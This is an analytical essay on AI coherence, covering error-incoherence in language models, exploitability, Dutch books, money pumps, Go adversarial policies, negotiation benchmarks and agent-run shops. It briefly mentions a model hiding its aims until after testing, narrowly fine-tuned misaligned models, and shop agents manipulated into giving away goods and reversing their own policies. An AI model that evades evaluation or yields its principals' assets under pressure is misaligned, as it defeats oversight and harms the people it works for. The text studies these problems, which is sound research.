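These results are compatible, because larger models can give more consistent answers while variation makes up more of the error that remains. Hägele and colleagues wanted to know what a failure looks like, and the share of error that comes from variation is informative about that. A failure on a question that a model usually gets right is unsystematic. But the share is a poor guide to whether one model is more consistent than another. The four other measures are better evidence for that, and by those measures the larger models are more consistent, at least on a fixed set of questions.

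The same objection doesn't explain the results on reasoning length. Error-incoherence rose as accuracy fell in those results, but the effect Graham and colleagues describe would tend to make both rise or fall together. The link between long reasoning and inconsistent errors is therefore better supported than the link with model size, though its cause is unclear.

### Transformers trained to imitate an optimizer

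A language model's goals are hard to observe, so the team also built a case where the goal was known. It trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a simple program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions by repeatedly stepping downhill. The networks had between 47 thousand and 5 million parameters and learned from thousands of recorded paths. In the test, each network started from 4,096 points and took 2,048 steps, each step beginning where the network's own previous step had ended.

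Larger networks predicted individual steps better and followed the right path for longer. Error-incoherence rose as the networks took more steps. For the smaller networks, it leveled off at a lower value because they got stuck and their positions varied less. As networks grew, squared bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

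RobertM objected that a consistent error may come from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. A small network that always stops halfway down the bowl has a large bias, but it has simply failed to imitate the program. If bias in small networks mostly reflects inability, the rapid fall in bias as networks grow is weak evidence about whether larger systems will have the goals their developers intended.

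One author replied that measured trends in simple systems often extend to much larger ones, and that he trusted such trends more than thought experiments. But even a reliable trend in bias would not show whether the bias comes from a wrong goal.

Variance also means something different in this experiment than in the others. The team ran the networks without any randomness, so a network would always take the same path from the same starting point. The variance is therefore between starting points, whereas on the benchmark questions it was between repeated attempts at the same problem.

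### Error-incoherence and the pursuit of a goal

In discussions of AI risk, "coherent" usually describes a system that steers toward some goal. RobertM's main objection is that error-incoherence measures something else. He imagines a model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001. Nearly all its error comes from variance, so its error-incoherence is close to 1. Yet both kinds of error are very small, and the model might pursue a goal extremely well. A broken program that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an error-incoherence of 0, though it pursues no goal.

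The author who replied said he would still prefer the model with almost no bias. He argued that if it pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, that goal would probably differ between runs and change over time. This is a reasonable expectation for situations like those in the test, but the figures don't show how the model would behave in other situations.

RobertM also complained that the paper assumes models don't deliberately hide their aims. The author answered that such a model would consistently produce an outcome that people don't want, and so would have a large bias. But if the model behaved well until after the test, its hidden aim would add nothing to the measured bias or variance.

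Varied behavior can also serve a goal. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent is to choose each move at random with equal probability. If a test counted only one of the three moves as correct, an ideal player would score about 0.94 on the team's main measure of error-incoherence.

Failures with different causes can all add to variance. An agent might delete the wrong file because it lost track of an instruction it read hours earlier, or because it never checked what the file contained. Either mistake adds to the variance if it happens on only some attempts. A tester could distinguish the two causes by repeating the instruction just before the decision, which would help an agent that had lost track of it but not one that had never checked the file.

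Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias also has more than one source. A model may consistently fall short of its training objective, or the objective may differ from what its developers wanted. They believe the second source was unimportant in their own tasks. Where it is present, they expect it to dominate the error eventually, because the other parts of the error shrink as models improve. Even on their account, then, a very capable model with a badly chosen training objective would fail consistently.

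The paper gives two reasons to expect inconsistent failures. Small deviations tend to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them, and only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a complex system could behave amount to optimizing a fixed goal. RobertM quoted a response to the second argument in which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training reliably finds them. The author agreed, and said his point was that developers have to work for almost every property they want. The second argument therefore doesn't show that consistent pursuit of a goal is harder to train than other abilities.

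Hägele and colleagues revised their text after the criticism. In a comment under RobertM's post, one of them agreed that "coherence" had confused readers and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence." In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence inconsistent. They also warn that the method needs clear targets, such as correct answers or software tests, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives. They still suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals that nobody trained them to pursue.

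### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the bias-variance split on models released after the summer of 2025. Several studies have measured how much newer models vary between attempts, but not what share of their error comes from this variation.

Graham and colleagues asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, each of 175 questions 20 times. They chose questions with clear-cut answers or high stakes, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, so that contradictions would be unlikely to come from ambiguity or indifference. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grouped the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. The team then calculated the entropy of the groups, which is 0 if all 20 answers are compatible and about 0.20 if one contradicts the other 19.

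The 16 models averaged only 0.06. A model would get this score if it gave one contradictory answer out of 20 on 30% of the questions and none on the rest. But these questions are easy for frontier models, and Graham and colleagues stress that a low score doesn't prove that a model is coherent.

They also tested versions of GPT-4.1 with extra training on narrow data, a common way to study misaligned AI. A version trained to write insecure code averaged 0.89 and sometimes gave incompatible accounts of who it was. It was also worse at school mathematics than before, so part of its inconsistency could come from lost ability. Several other versions contradicted themselves more than the original GPT-4.1 even though they were just as good at mathematics. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary data restored the original level of consistency in the versions trained on politically slanted economics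 answers. A model's consistency therefore depends on its training data as well as its capability.

Results for agents are less favorable to large models. Rabanser and colleagues found that consistency between runs often fell as models grew, although calibration, robustness and safety generally improved. Part of the fall in consistency may come from how they score it, as (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. If a small model succeeds 10 percent of the time and a larger one succeeds 50 percent of the time, the score falls from 0.64 to 0. The larger model gets a lower score because it sometimes solves a task that the smaller one nearly always fails.

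*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) has the most recent figures for hard tasks. It tests agents on engineering tasks in unfamiliar software projects, with five runs per task and partial credit. The two strongest models got full credit on similar shares of their runs, 26.6 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 23.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But Opus 5.5's scores varied more between runs of the same task, with an average standard deviation of 13.6 points, compared with 7.3 for Astra. Opus 5.5 got full credit at least once on 47 tasks, and on all five runs for 9 of them. Astra got full credit at least once on 36 tasks, and on all five runs for 15 of them. Models of similar capability can therefore differ almost twofold in how much their results vary.

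Claude Fable 5.1 varied even more between runs of the same task, by 16.9 points. Yet its overall score was the most stable of any model's, because the increases and decreases on individual tasks canceled out.

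## Losses to weak and strong opponents

How much a model loses through its inconsistencies depends on its opponent. A model's exploitability is the most that any opponent in a stated class can gain, so the same model can have a different exploitability for each class. The class might contain everyone who can place one set of bets, every program that runs in under an hour, or every possible player of a game.

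### Best responses in rock-paper-scissors

Suppose the loser of each round of rock-paper-scissors pays the winner 1, and a player chooses rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. An opponent who always chooses paper wins 40 percent of rounds and loses 30 percent, for an average gain of 0.1 a round. An opponent who always chooses rock gains nothing on average, and one who always chooses scissors loses 0.1. An opponent who picks moves at random also gains nothing on average, so a test against random play would not reveal the player's weakness.

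Always playing paper is the *best response* here, meaning the strategy that earns the most against this player. No mixture of moves can beat it, because a mixture earns the average of what its moves earn. Two strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* if each is a best response to the other. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) gives the usual definition of exploitability for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A player's exploitability is what a best-responding opponent earns minus what that opponent would earn at equilibrium. For the player who favors rock, this is 0.1 − 0 = 0.1.

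Even an opponent who exploits the player's weakness needs many rounds to be sure of a gain. Always playing paper earns 1 with probability 0.4, 0 with probability 0.3 and −1 with probability 0.3, so the variance of a single round is 0.7 − 0.1² = 0.69. The average over n rounds has a standard error of √(0.69/n), and the expected gain of 0.1 reaches two standard errors at n = 4 × 0.69 / 0.01 = 276 rounds. If the player chose rock 34 percent of the time and paper and scissors 33 percent each, exploitability would be a tenth as large, at 0.01, and the opponent would need about 26,800 rounds, roughly a hundred times as many.

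An exploitable player isn't necessarily incoherent. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who believes the opponent moves at random expects to gain zero from every move, so by that person's own probabilities, choosing rock 40 percent of the time is as good as any other strategy. The belief is wrong but involves no contradiction. Low exploitability also doesn't guarantee high winnings. An equilibrium player can't lose on average to any opponent, but only breaks even on average against one who always picks rock.

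### Bettors with different powers

In betting, an opponent's strength depends partly on how many bets it can combine. Dragonevskiy ranks opponents by the number of logically linked claims they can use at once. The model in the earlier example gives each of three candidates for one seat a probability of 0.5. An opponent limited to two claims cannot guarantee a gain against this model, but one that can use three can. It sells the model a third of a ticket on each candidate, collects 0.5 in total and pays out at most 0.33, for a guaranteed gain of 0.17 per unit staked.

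A contradiction can be harder to find in a longer list. If the model gives each of ten candidates a probability of 1/9, any nine of the answers are coherent, so only an opponent who uses all ten can profit. The gain is also much smaller, at about 0.011 per unit staked.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) analyzes another kind of opponent, one that trades both before and after the model learns something. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 today. It also predicts that tomorrow's weather bulletin is equally likely to be good or bad, and it would update its probability of rain to 0.7 after one and 0.3 after the other. Those later probabilities average 0.5, which doesn't match today's 0.6.

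An opponent can profit from the mismatch in three steps:

1. Today, it sells the model a rain ticket for 0.60.
2. Also today, it pays the model 0.50 for a contract that will pay whatever price the model puts on rain after the bulletin.
3. After the bulletin, it buys the rain ticket back at the model's new price, using the payment from the contract.

The opponent keeps 0.10 whatever the bulletin says and whether or not it rains. Yet the model's answers today may be perfectly coherent with one another, so an opponent who could bet only once might find nothing to exploit. The model avoids every loss of this kind only if today's forecast equals the average of the forecasts it expects to make later.

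A description of an opponent also includes the stakes it can set. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) looks for Dutch books in a model's probabilities and records only whether one exists, because an opponent could multiply all the stakes to gain any amount. The arbitrage profit limits this gain by fixing the total stake. A yes-or-no score treats a mismatch of 0.001 and one of 0.4 as equally bad, which makes sense only if the opponent has unlimited money and the model will accept any bet.

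### Logical induction and the limits of the exploiter

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a weaker standard than full coherence for reasoners that can't know every logical consequence of their beliefs. Their reasoner works like a market, setting prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical statements every day and revising them as proofs arrive. Andrews points out that the standard resembles the one behind Dutch books, but applies to logical statements instead of ordinary events.

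The opponents are all traders that can compute their trades for day n in time polynomial in n. A trader that has to search through every possible proof before each trade is usually too slow. The standard is that none of these traders makes *unbounded profit*, which means that its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. The limit on losses rules out strategies that need unlimited credit, such as doubling the stake after every lost bet.

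Suppose a trader has a quick way to recognize one class of true statements, and the market prices each of them at 0.3. If the trader buys one ticket a day, it gains 0.7 each time a proof arrives, and its total profit grows without limit. The market can therefore meet the standard only if its prices for these statements eventually approach 1.

The market may still misprice the first million statements and lose 700,000 before it improves. The standard permits this because the loss is finite. So no finite test can show a violation, since a market that has lost every day for a year might stop losing tomorrow. Logical induction shows that resisting every efficient opponent in the long run is possible in principle, but a tester can't use it to predict how much a given model will lose this month.

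Limited computation also constrains the exploiter. Dragonevskiy cites the result that checking whether an arbitrary set of probabilities is coherent is *NP-complete*. No known method solves every problem of this kind in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists think none exists. If the exploiter may combine only a fixed number of claims, such as three, the check stays manageable however long the full list of claims is.

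A model with thousands of linked beliefs almost certainly has contradictions that neither it nor its opponents can find in a reasonable time. To exploit a contradiction, an opponent must find a promising set of bets and also rule out every combination of outcomes in which the set loses. As models get better at noticing contradictions, opponents built from the same models should get better at finding them too. Tests with a fixed opponent would not measure the opponents' improvement.

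### From inconsistent answers to losing trades

Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, in *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), applied the theory directly to language models. They constructed Dutch books from the models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences, which explicitly links inconsistency to loss. The money pump index similarly measures how much money could be extracted from a buyer who makes contradictory purchases.

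Such a construction starts from answers the opponent has already seen. To collect the money, the opponent must also get the model to accept the trades. A model that remembers the earlier trades might notice that they form a circle and refuse. But an opponent can often avoid this by making each offer in a new conversation. A company that runs thousands of separate copies of a model, all spending from one account, would therefore be a much easier target than a single copy that keeps a record of its trades.

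### Games with computable best responses

In small games, a computer can calculate the exact best response, so testers can measure how much less a weaker opponent wins. Caen and colleagues used Leduc Hold'em, a form of poker with six cards and two betting rounds. They distorted a near-perfect equilibrium strategy to create 12 flawed players, such as "maniacs" that raise too often and "over-callers" that almost never fold. They then trained StratFormer, a small neural network, to recognize an opponent's habits and exploit them. It trained on 50 other players made in the same way, but not on these 12.

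The table shows how much three opponents of different strengths won from five of the players, in big blinds (a betting unit) per hand. The last column shows each player's exploitability.

| Flawed player | Equilibrium opponent | StratFormer | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive, mild | 0.041 | −0.016 | 0.15 |
| Over-caller, mild | 0.006 | −0.165 | 0.23 |
| Over-caller, strong | 0.006 | 0.019 | 0.53 |
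| Loose and aggressive, strong | 0.027 | 0.220 | 0.60 |
| Maniac, strong | 0.018 | 0.839 | 1.26 |

The equilibrium opponent won almost nothing from any of them. StratFormer won two thirds of the possible gain from the strong maniac but only about 4 percent from the strong over-caller, and it lost money to the mild over-caller. Measured with StratFormer alone, the two over-callers would seem nearly unexploitable. A loss to one opponent is only a lower bound on exploitability, and the bound can be very loose.

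None of the players in that study was a language model. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game. In the simplest, the model and its opponent each chose A or B every round. The model could see all the payoffs and past moves, but had to infer the fixed probability with which the opponent chose A. The other two were a larger version of Kuhn poker and The Chameleon, a word game in which players try to identify the one person who doesn't know a secret word.

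The team trained simple statistical predictors, called probes, to read facts about the game from a model's internal activity. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the model's stated estimates. For example, they predicted an opponent's hidden card better than the model did when asked. The team calculated that choosing the best action given the information a probe recovered would have raised the model's payoff in about 95 percent of games.

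So a large part of the loss came from acting badly on available information. This is close to incoherence under the joint test of beliefs and preferences, since there may be no single set of beliefs and goals that fits both the information the model seems to have and its actions. But a probe extracts the most accurate information it can, and the model may not have used that information as a belief. The main prompt for the A-or-B games also asked for a single letter, so the model couldn't reason in its answer. Opponents in those games had different habits but didn't adapt to the model, so the study doesn't show how much a best-responding opponent could win.

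### Opponents trained against a particular model

For most realistic tasks, nobody can calculate a best response. The nearest substitute is to train an opponent against the model under test and measure how much the opponent wins from it.

Dragonevskiy did this with bets, using a small trader network that learned which sets of linked claims to bet on. In an earlier experiment, training a language model against an exact version of the trader cut the profit from contradictions between a claim and its negation by a factor of about 100. But in half of those runs, the model ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a term that rewarded accurate confidence fixed this for the smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, models with near-zero incoherence were still almost totally confident on most questions. A model can therefore become hard for these traders to exploit without its probabilities becoming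 any more useful.

The target may also be learning. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) used two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small model. One was an ordinary learner that adjusted after each block of 20 rounds to earn more. The other, the "shaper," adjusted only after five such blocks, so its training rewarded it for how its moves affected the other's learning.

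When two ordinary learners played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both ended up betraying each other every time, which is the game's equilibrium. A shaper steered its partner toward outcomes the shaper could exploit, in this game and in two other competitive games. The comparison covers two levels of opponent strength, ordinary learner and shaper. It also shows that adapting doesn't always protect a player, because an opponent can exploit how the player adapts.

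#### Superhuman Go programs

Computer Go provides the classic example of a system with excellent average results and a terrible worst case. By 2022, the program KataGo was far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it was weak enough at Go that human amateurs could beat it. Its main strategy was to get KataGo to build a large circular group of stones, which KataGo failed to recognize was in danger until it was too late. A strong human player learned the same strategy and used it without a computer's help.

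The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so opponents can't all be placed on one scale from weak to strong. A rating based on average results would put this adversary near the bottom, even though it was one of the opponents most likely to beat KataGo.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defenses: training on hand-built positions that contain the trap, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the original attack. But new adversaries trained against each defended program again won most of their games, usually with another version of the circular trap. Testing with only the old adversary would have suggested that the problem was solved.

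The same test on language models would need a rule for how much the opponent can practice. A tester could allow every model's opponent the same number of practice games, then repeat the test with ten times as many. If stronger models lost less in both tests, this would be good evidence that they were becoming harder to exploit. If the difference vanished with more practice, the stronger models' weaknesses would only take longer to find.

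### Bargaining against simulated opponents

Bargaining is closer to the work that companies want AI agents to do. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, in which a model buys or sells one item by exchanging prices and messages with a simulated partner. The partner is a program with a secret price limit, a degree of urgency and a conciliatory, neutral or aggressive stance. Another language model writes the partner's messages but does not affect its prices.

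The main score is *surplus efficiency*. If a buyer will pay up to 100 and the seller will accept as little as 80, any price between them benefits both, and the surplus is 20. A buyer who gets a price of 86 captures 14 of that 20, for a score of 0.70. Both score 0 if they fail to agree.

Thirteen models each played 1,800 rounds of negotiation. In a third of the rounds, no price could suit both sides. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 0.694, and GPT-4o-mini the lowest, 0.189. A simple rule that always conceded 30 percent of the remaining distance to its own limit scored 0.387. Every model except GPT-4o-mini closed at least 95 percent of the possible deals, so the share of successful deals is a poor measure of how well a model bargains.

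Newer or larger models didn't always do better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.660, clearly below its predecessor, and the open-weight Gemma 4 31B matched Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.64. GPT-5.5 did improve on GPT-5.4, scoring 0.606 against 0.531.

#### Why the models left money on the table

The team had written the partner's program, so it could calculate a near-optimal strategy and test why models fell short of it. It gave some models the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the partner's secrets, and then told them the secrets themselves.

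Giving Claude Opus 4.7 the exact probabilities closed only 1 percent of its gap, but telling it the secrets closed the gap completely. Opus 4.7 therefore bargained well with full information but struggled to act under uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.6, the exact probabilities closed 18 percent of the gap and the secrets closed another 53 percent, leaving 29 percent. GPT-4o-mini had a much larger gap, and 98 percent of it remained even when the model knew the secrets.

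All 13 models earned between 0.009 and 0.063 less when the partner's messages gave honest clues to its stance than when the messages were neutral. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to friendly messages leading models to concede too much and pressure making their play brittle.

The study paired models with six types of bargaining partner. Most models scored lowest against the adversarial type, which bargained hard and applied pressure. But even an optimal bargainer would earn less from a partner that concedes less, so the lower scores alone don't measure exploitability. Some partners reacted to the model's recent concessions, but all six types followed fixed policies that nobody had tuned to beat a particular model, so they probably fall well short of a best response.

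In a version with prices from 831 real Amazon products, the 11 models tested kept nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The range of prices both sides could accept was much narrower relative to the range of allowed prices. Models in the upper half tended to gain and those in the lower half to lose, so the gap between models on this test widened as the task got harder.

### Bargaining between models

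Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language models bargain with one another over supply contracts. Only the buyer knew whether demand for its product was high or low. The buyer and seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. The full study covers 9,840 negotiations and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba.

In the 2,160 core negotiations, each model faced a copy of itself. The pairs reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the largest possible joint profit. But they took 2.98 rounds on average, when ideal bargainers would need 1.25. The rules reduced profits with every round, and after this reduction the pairs kept only 66.2 percent.

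| Model tier | Average rounds | Joint profit before delay costs | Joint profit after delay costs | Contracts that lose money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |

More capable models wrote better contracts and stopped accepting ones that lost them money. But they took longer, so after delay costs the flagship models did no better than the baseline ones. The delay costs were severe, in some cases cutting profits by more than half each round. Liang and Xu treat them as a stress test, since a round between two AI agents takes only seconds in practice.

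The models' provider was a better predictor of who gained than their capability rank. In self-play, the buyer took an average of 40 percent of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures show which role a model plays better, but they don't measure how exploitable it is, because one copy's loss is the other's gain. In the matches between providers, which are more informative, the Qwen flagship kept only 27 percent as a seller, while Google's kept 48 percent as a seller and took 67 percent as a buyer.

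Capability helped a little among OpenAI's models. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer against a GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share fell from 37.9 to 35.2 percent. Liang and Xu contrast their results with Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings and the more capable agents sold at higher prices and bought at lower ones. Both results could hold if capability helps among models with similar training, but differences in training matter more than capability when the models come from different providers.

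The instructions mattered more than the models' providers or capabilities. The prompt told both sides how patient each one was, and those patience levels explained 90 percent of the variation in the split. A company could therefore change its agent's share by rewriting a line of the prompt, without changing the model. The study varied opponents by provider and capability, but no model trained or practiced to beat a particular opponent.

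#### Poor bargains and incoherence

A model that gets a small share of the profit has made a poor deal, but it has not necessarily contradicted itself. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate over a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay $235,000 or less. People in the same situation typically settled at $230,000, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, which left the seller with no gain. A seller who accepts that price every time bargains weakly but has consistent preferences.

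A model can also understand its partner and still bargain badly. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as the price, color and warranty. In some trials, one side received a ranked list of what the other wanted. The models identified these priorities early in their reasoning, but sellers with the list ended up worse off than sellers without it. They tended to concede what buyers wanted without asking for enough in return. Final agreements followed the first price proposed more closely than they followed either side's preferences.

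This is also a reason to be cautious about tests in which one language model faces another. If models make poor use of information about an opponent, they will be bad at exploiting it, and the model being tested may look safer than it would against a skilled person or a specially trained program.

Accepting the money-losing contracts in Liang and Xu's study comes closer to incoherence, because the instructions told each model to reject them. But a model that accepts one may have miscalculated its expected sales. A tester could check this by asking the model to state the profit before it decides. If the model gives a loss of 50 and still accepts, its choice contradicts its stated goal, but if it gives a profit of 50, the mistake is in the arithmetic.

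The tester could look for a money pump by having the same model buy and sell the same item in separate conversations, and checking whether it pays more than it later accepts. A model that buys and sells at 80 doesn't lose money this way, even if a better negotiator would have bought at 70.

### Shops run by language models

In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model manages a vending machine over many simulated months and deals with many different people. It has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and pay daily fees. The second version, from late 2025, lasts a simulated year, gives the model $500 to start with and includes suppliers who try to overcharge. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026.

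The models have made strong progress, but on a test of fixed difficulty. They all face the same kinds of suppliers, which don't get more cunning as the models improve. In a separate version, several models compete at the same location, so the opposition gets stronger as the competing models do. Neither version includes a supplier or competitor trained to exploit a particular model. The final balance also depends on many skills, such as forecasting demand and remembering orders, so it can't show how much money a model lost through inconsistency.

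Real customers do adapt. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money. Employees talked it into discounts and free items, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It sometimes agreed that the discounts were a bad idea and announced that it would end them, but offered them again within days. Repeatedly returning to a policy it had rejected looks more like inconsistency than making a poor bargain does.

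The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer Claude models with better tools and stricter procedures, and the shop mostly made a profit. That month, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a similar shop in its newsroom, where journalists set out to manipulate the agent. They persuaded it to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. The two shops differed in more than their customers, so they aren't a controlled test of opponent strength. But the newsroom shop lost money to people who kept trying new arguments until one worked, which is much closer to a search for a best response than anything in the simulated shops.

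## What a trend must show to support convergence toward ideal agency

A shop that loses money to persistent customers gives its owner a reason to fix it. The main argument for the convergence claim starts from this kind of pressure:

1. If no single utility function fits an agent's choices, some series of offers will lead it to give up something it values for nothing.
2. Such losses are large and frequent enough to matter.
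3. Training, competition or the agent's own changes to itself remove behavior that causes them.
4. So agents come to resemble expected-utility maximizers as they become more capable.

Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of the convergence claim in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*. He argued that self-improving systems converge on an architecture from John von Neumann's work in economics and allocate their physical and computing resources by one universal principle.

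Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on the subject illustrates the losses with a puzzle about gambles. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 9 percent chance of $5 million to a 10 percent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has utility 0, the first preference requires u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million). The second requires 0.09 × u($5 million) > 0.1 × u($1 million). Dividing this by 0.1 gives 0.9 × u($5 million) > u($1 million), which contradicts the first inequality, so no utility function fits both preferences.

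Now suppose a switch decides which of the two long shots a person gets. It starts on the 10 percent chance of $1 million, and the person pays a cent to move it to the 9 percent chance of $5 million. Someone then rolls a ten-sided die, and the person can win only if it lands on 9. If it does, the original setting now guarantees $1 million and the new one gives a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so the person pays another cent to move the switch back.

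Someone who looked ahead would leave the switch alone, because after a 9 they would want the original setting anyway. Gustafsson has a different argument against such preferences that also works on agents who look ahead, but it assumes that their preferences are complete and transitive.

On Yudkowsky's account, it is enough for convergence that the agent, its training process or its programmers respond to particular losses by removing the behavior that caused them, even if nobody objects to incoherence as such.

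### Can every incoherent agent lose?

Writers on AI safety often cite "coherence theorems" to support the first step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) argues that none of these theorems supports it.

| Theorem | What it states | What the argument still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy the four axioms | A link between breaking the axioms and losing something |
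| Savage | Similar, but derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences | The same link |
| Dutch book | Incoherent probabilities allow a guaranteed loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Losses, and any constraint on preferences |
| Complete class | A policy avoids being worse than some alternative if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

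This allows for an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility but never accepts a needless loss. Thornley's example is an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose a woman has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. But she may also have no preference between the album and the egg plus a dollar. She then has a *preferential gap*, which the completeness axiom rules out.

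A trader could try to exploit the gap. She holds the egg, and the trader offers her the album for it. He then offers to give back the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. Neither trade goes against her preferences, so she might accept both and end up a dollar poorer.

Thornley proposes a rule that prevents this: never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Once she has given up the egg, she won't trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. The rule protects her from every money pump aimed at incomplete preferences.

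The rule also never makes her act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose the rule stopped her from choosing the option she preferred at the second stage. That option would have to be worse than the egg, and the other option would be worse still. She would have foreseen this and kept the egg.

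#### Gustafsson's four offers

Gustafsson agrees that the two trades don't force anyone to lose. He therefore designed a sequence of four offers, the *Precaution Money Pump*, that is meant to do so. The woman starts with the egg, and if she refuses every offer she keeps it for free:

1. Take the egg minus $1, or continue.
2. Take the egg minus $2, or continue.
3. Take the album, or continue.
4. Take the album minus $1, or keep the egg.

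She works backward from the end. At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might choose either option. Refusing the album at offer 3 could therefore leave her with the album minus $1 and can't lead to anything she prefers to the album, so she would take the album. Offer 2 is then effectively a choice between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again she might choose either. At offer 1, continuing could leave her with the egg minus $2 and can't lead to anything she prefers to the egg minus $1. She takes the egg minus $1 as a precaution, although she could have kept the egg for free.

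The reasoning assumes that only the options still available should affect a choice. Gustafsson defends this assumption by treating options the agent has already given up as sunk costs. Thornley's rule violates the assumption and so prevents the money pump. A woman who follows the rule won't take the album minus $1 after refusing the album, or the egg minus $2 after refusing the egg minus $1, so she can safely refuse the first offer.

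Gustafsson replies to similar proposals that it is hard to see why abandoning a plan would be irrational for someone who has no preference for sticking to it. But he is asking what rationality requires, whereas the convergence claim is about what AI systems will do. A system that follows Thornley's rule avoids the loss whether or not rationality requires the rule, so Thornley's argument is stronger than Gustafsson's for predicting AI systems. Completeness also matters for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume it.

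One reader objected in the comments that the cited results are real theorems about coherence, whatever Thornley calls them. The reader found completeness reasonable and challenged Thornley to describe an intelligent, economically useful system without it. They also thought few people held the view Thornley was attacking, since a powerful AI could easily break the axioms in some situation that never arises. Thornley answered that he was disputing the weaker claim that every agent that can't be represented as an expected-utility maximizer would accept a needless loss in at least one possible situation.

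A forced choice between two options can't distinguish a preferential gap from indifference, because a model might pick each option half the time in either case. A tester could look for gaps by improving one option slightly. If a model always chooses the egg plus $100 over the egg alone, but picks the album half the time whether or not the $100 is added to the egg, it probably has a gap.

Thornley's rule also requires a memory of past offers, so it can't protect a language model that receives each offer in a new conversation.

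### When is it worth removing an inconsistency?

An exploitable agent may have little reason to change. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's argument, points out that the expected utility theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will find a particular inconsistency and use it to take $50. The expected loss is half a cent, so removing the inconsistency is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

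An agent can also stop the loss without fixing its preferences. In Yudkowsky's version of the money pump, a traveler takes a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley, paying $50 for each ride. After losing $150, the traveler could refuse to repeat the trip. Training that penalizes such trips might therefore produce an agent that recognizes circular trades but still has no utility function over cities.

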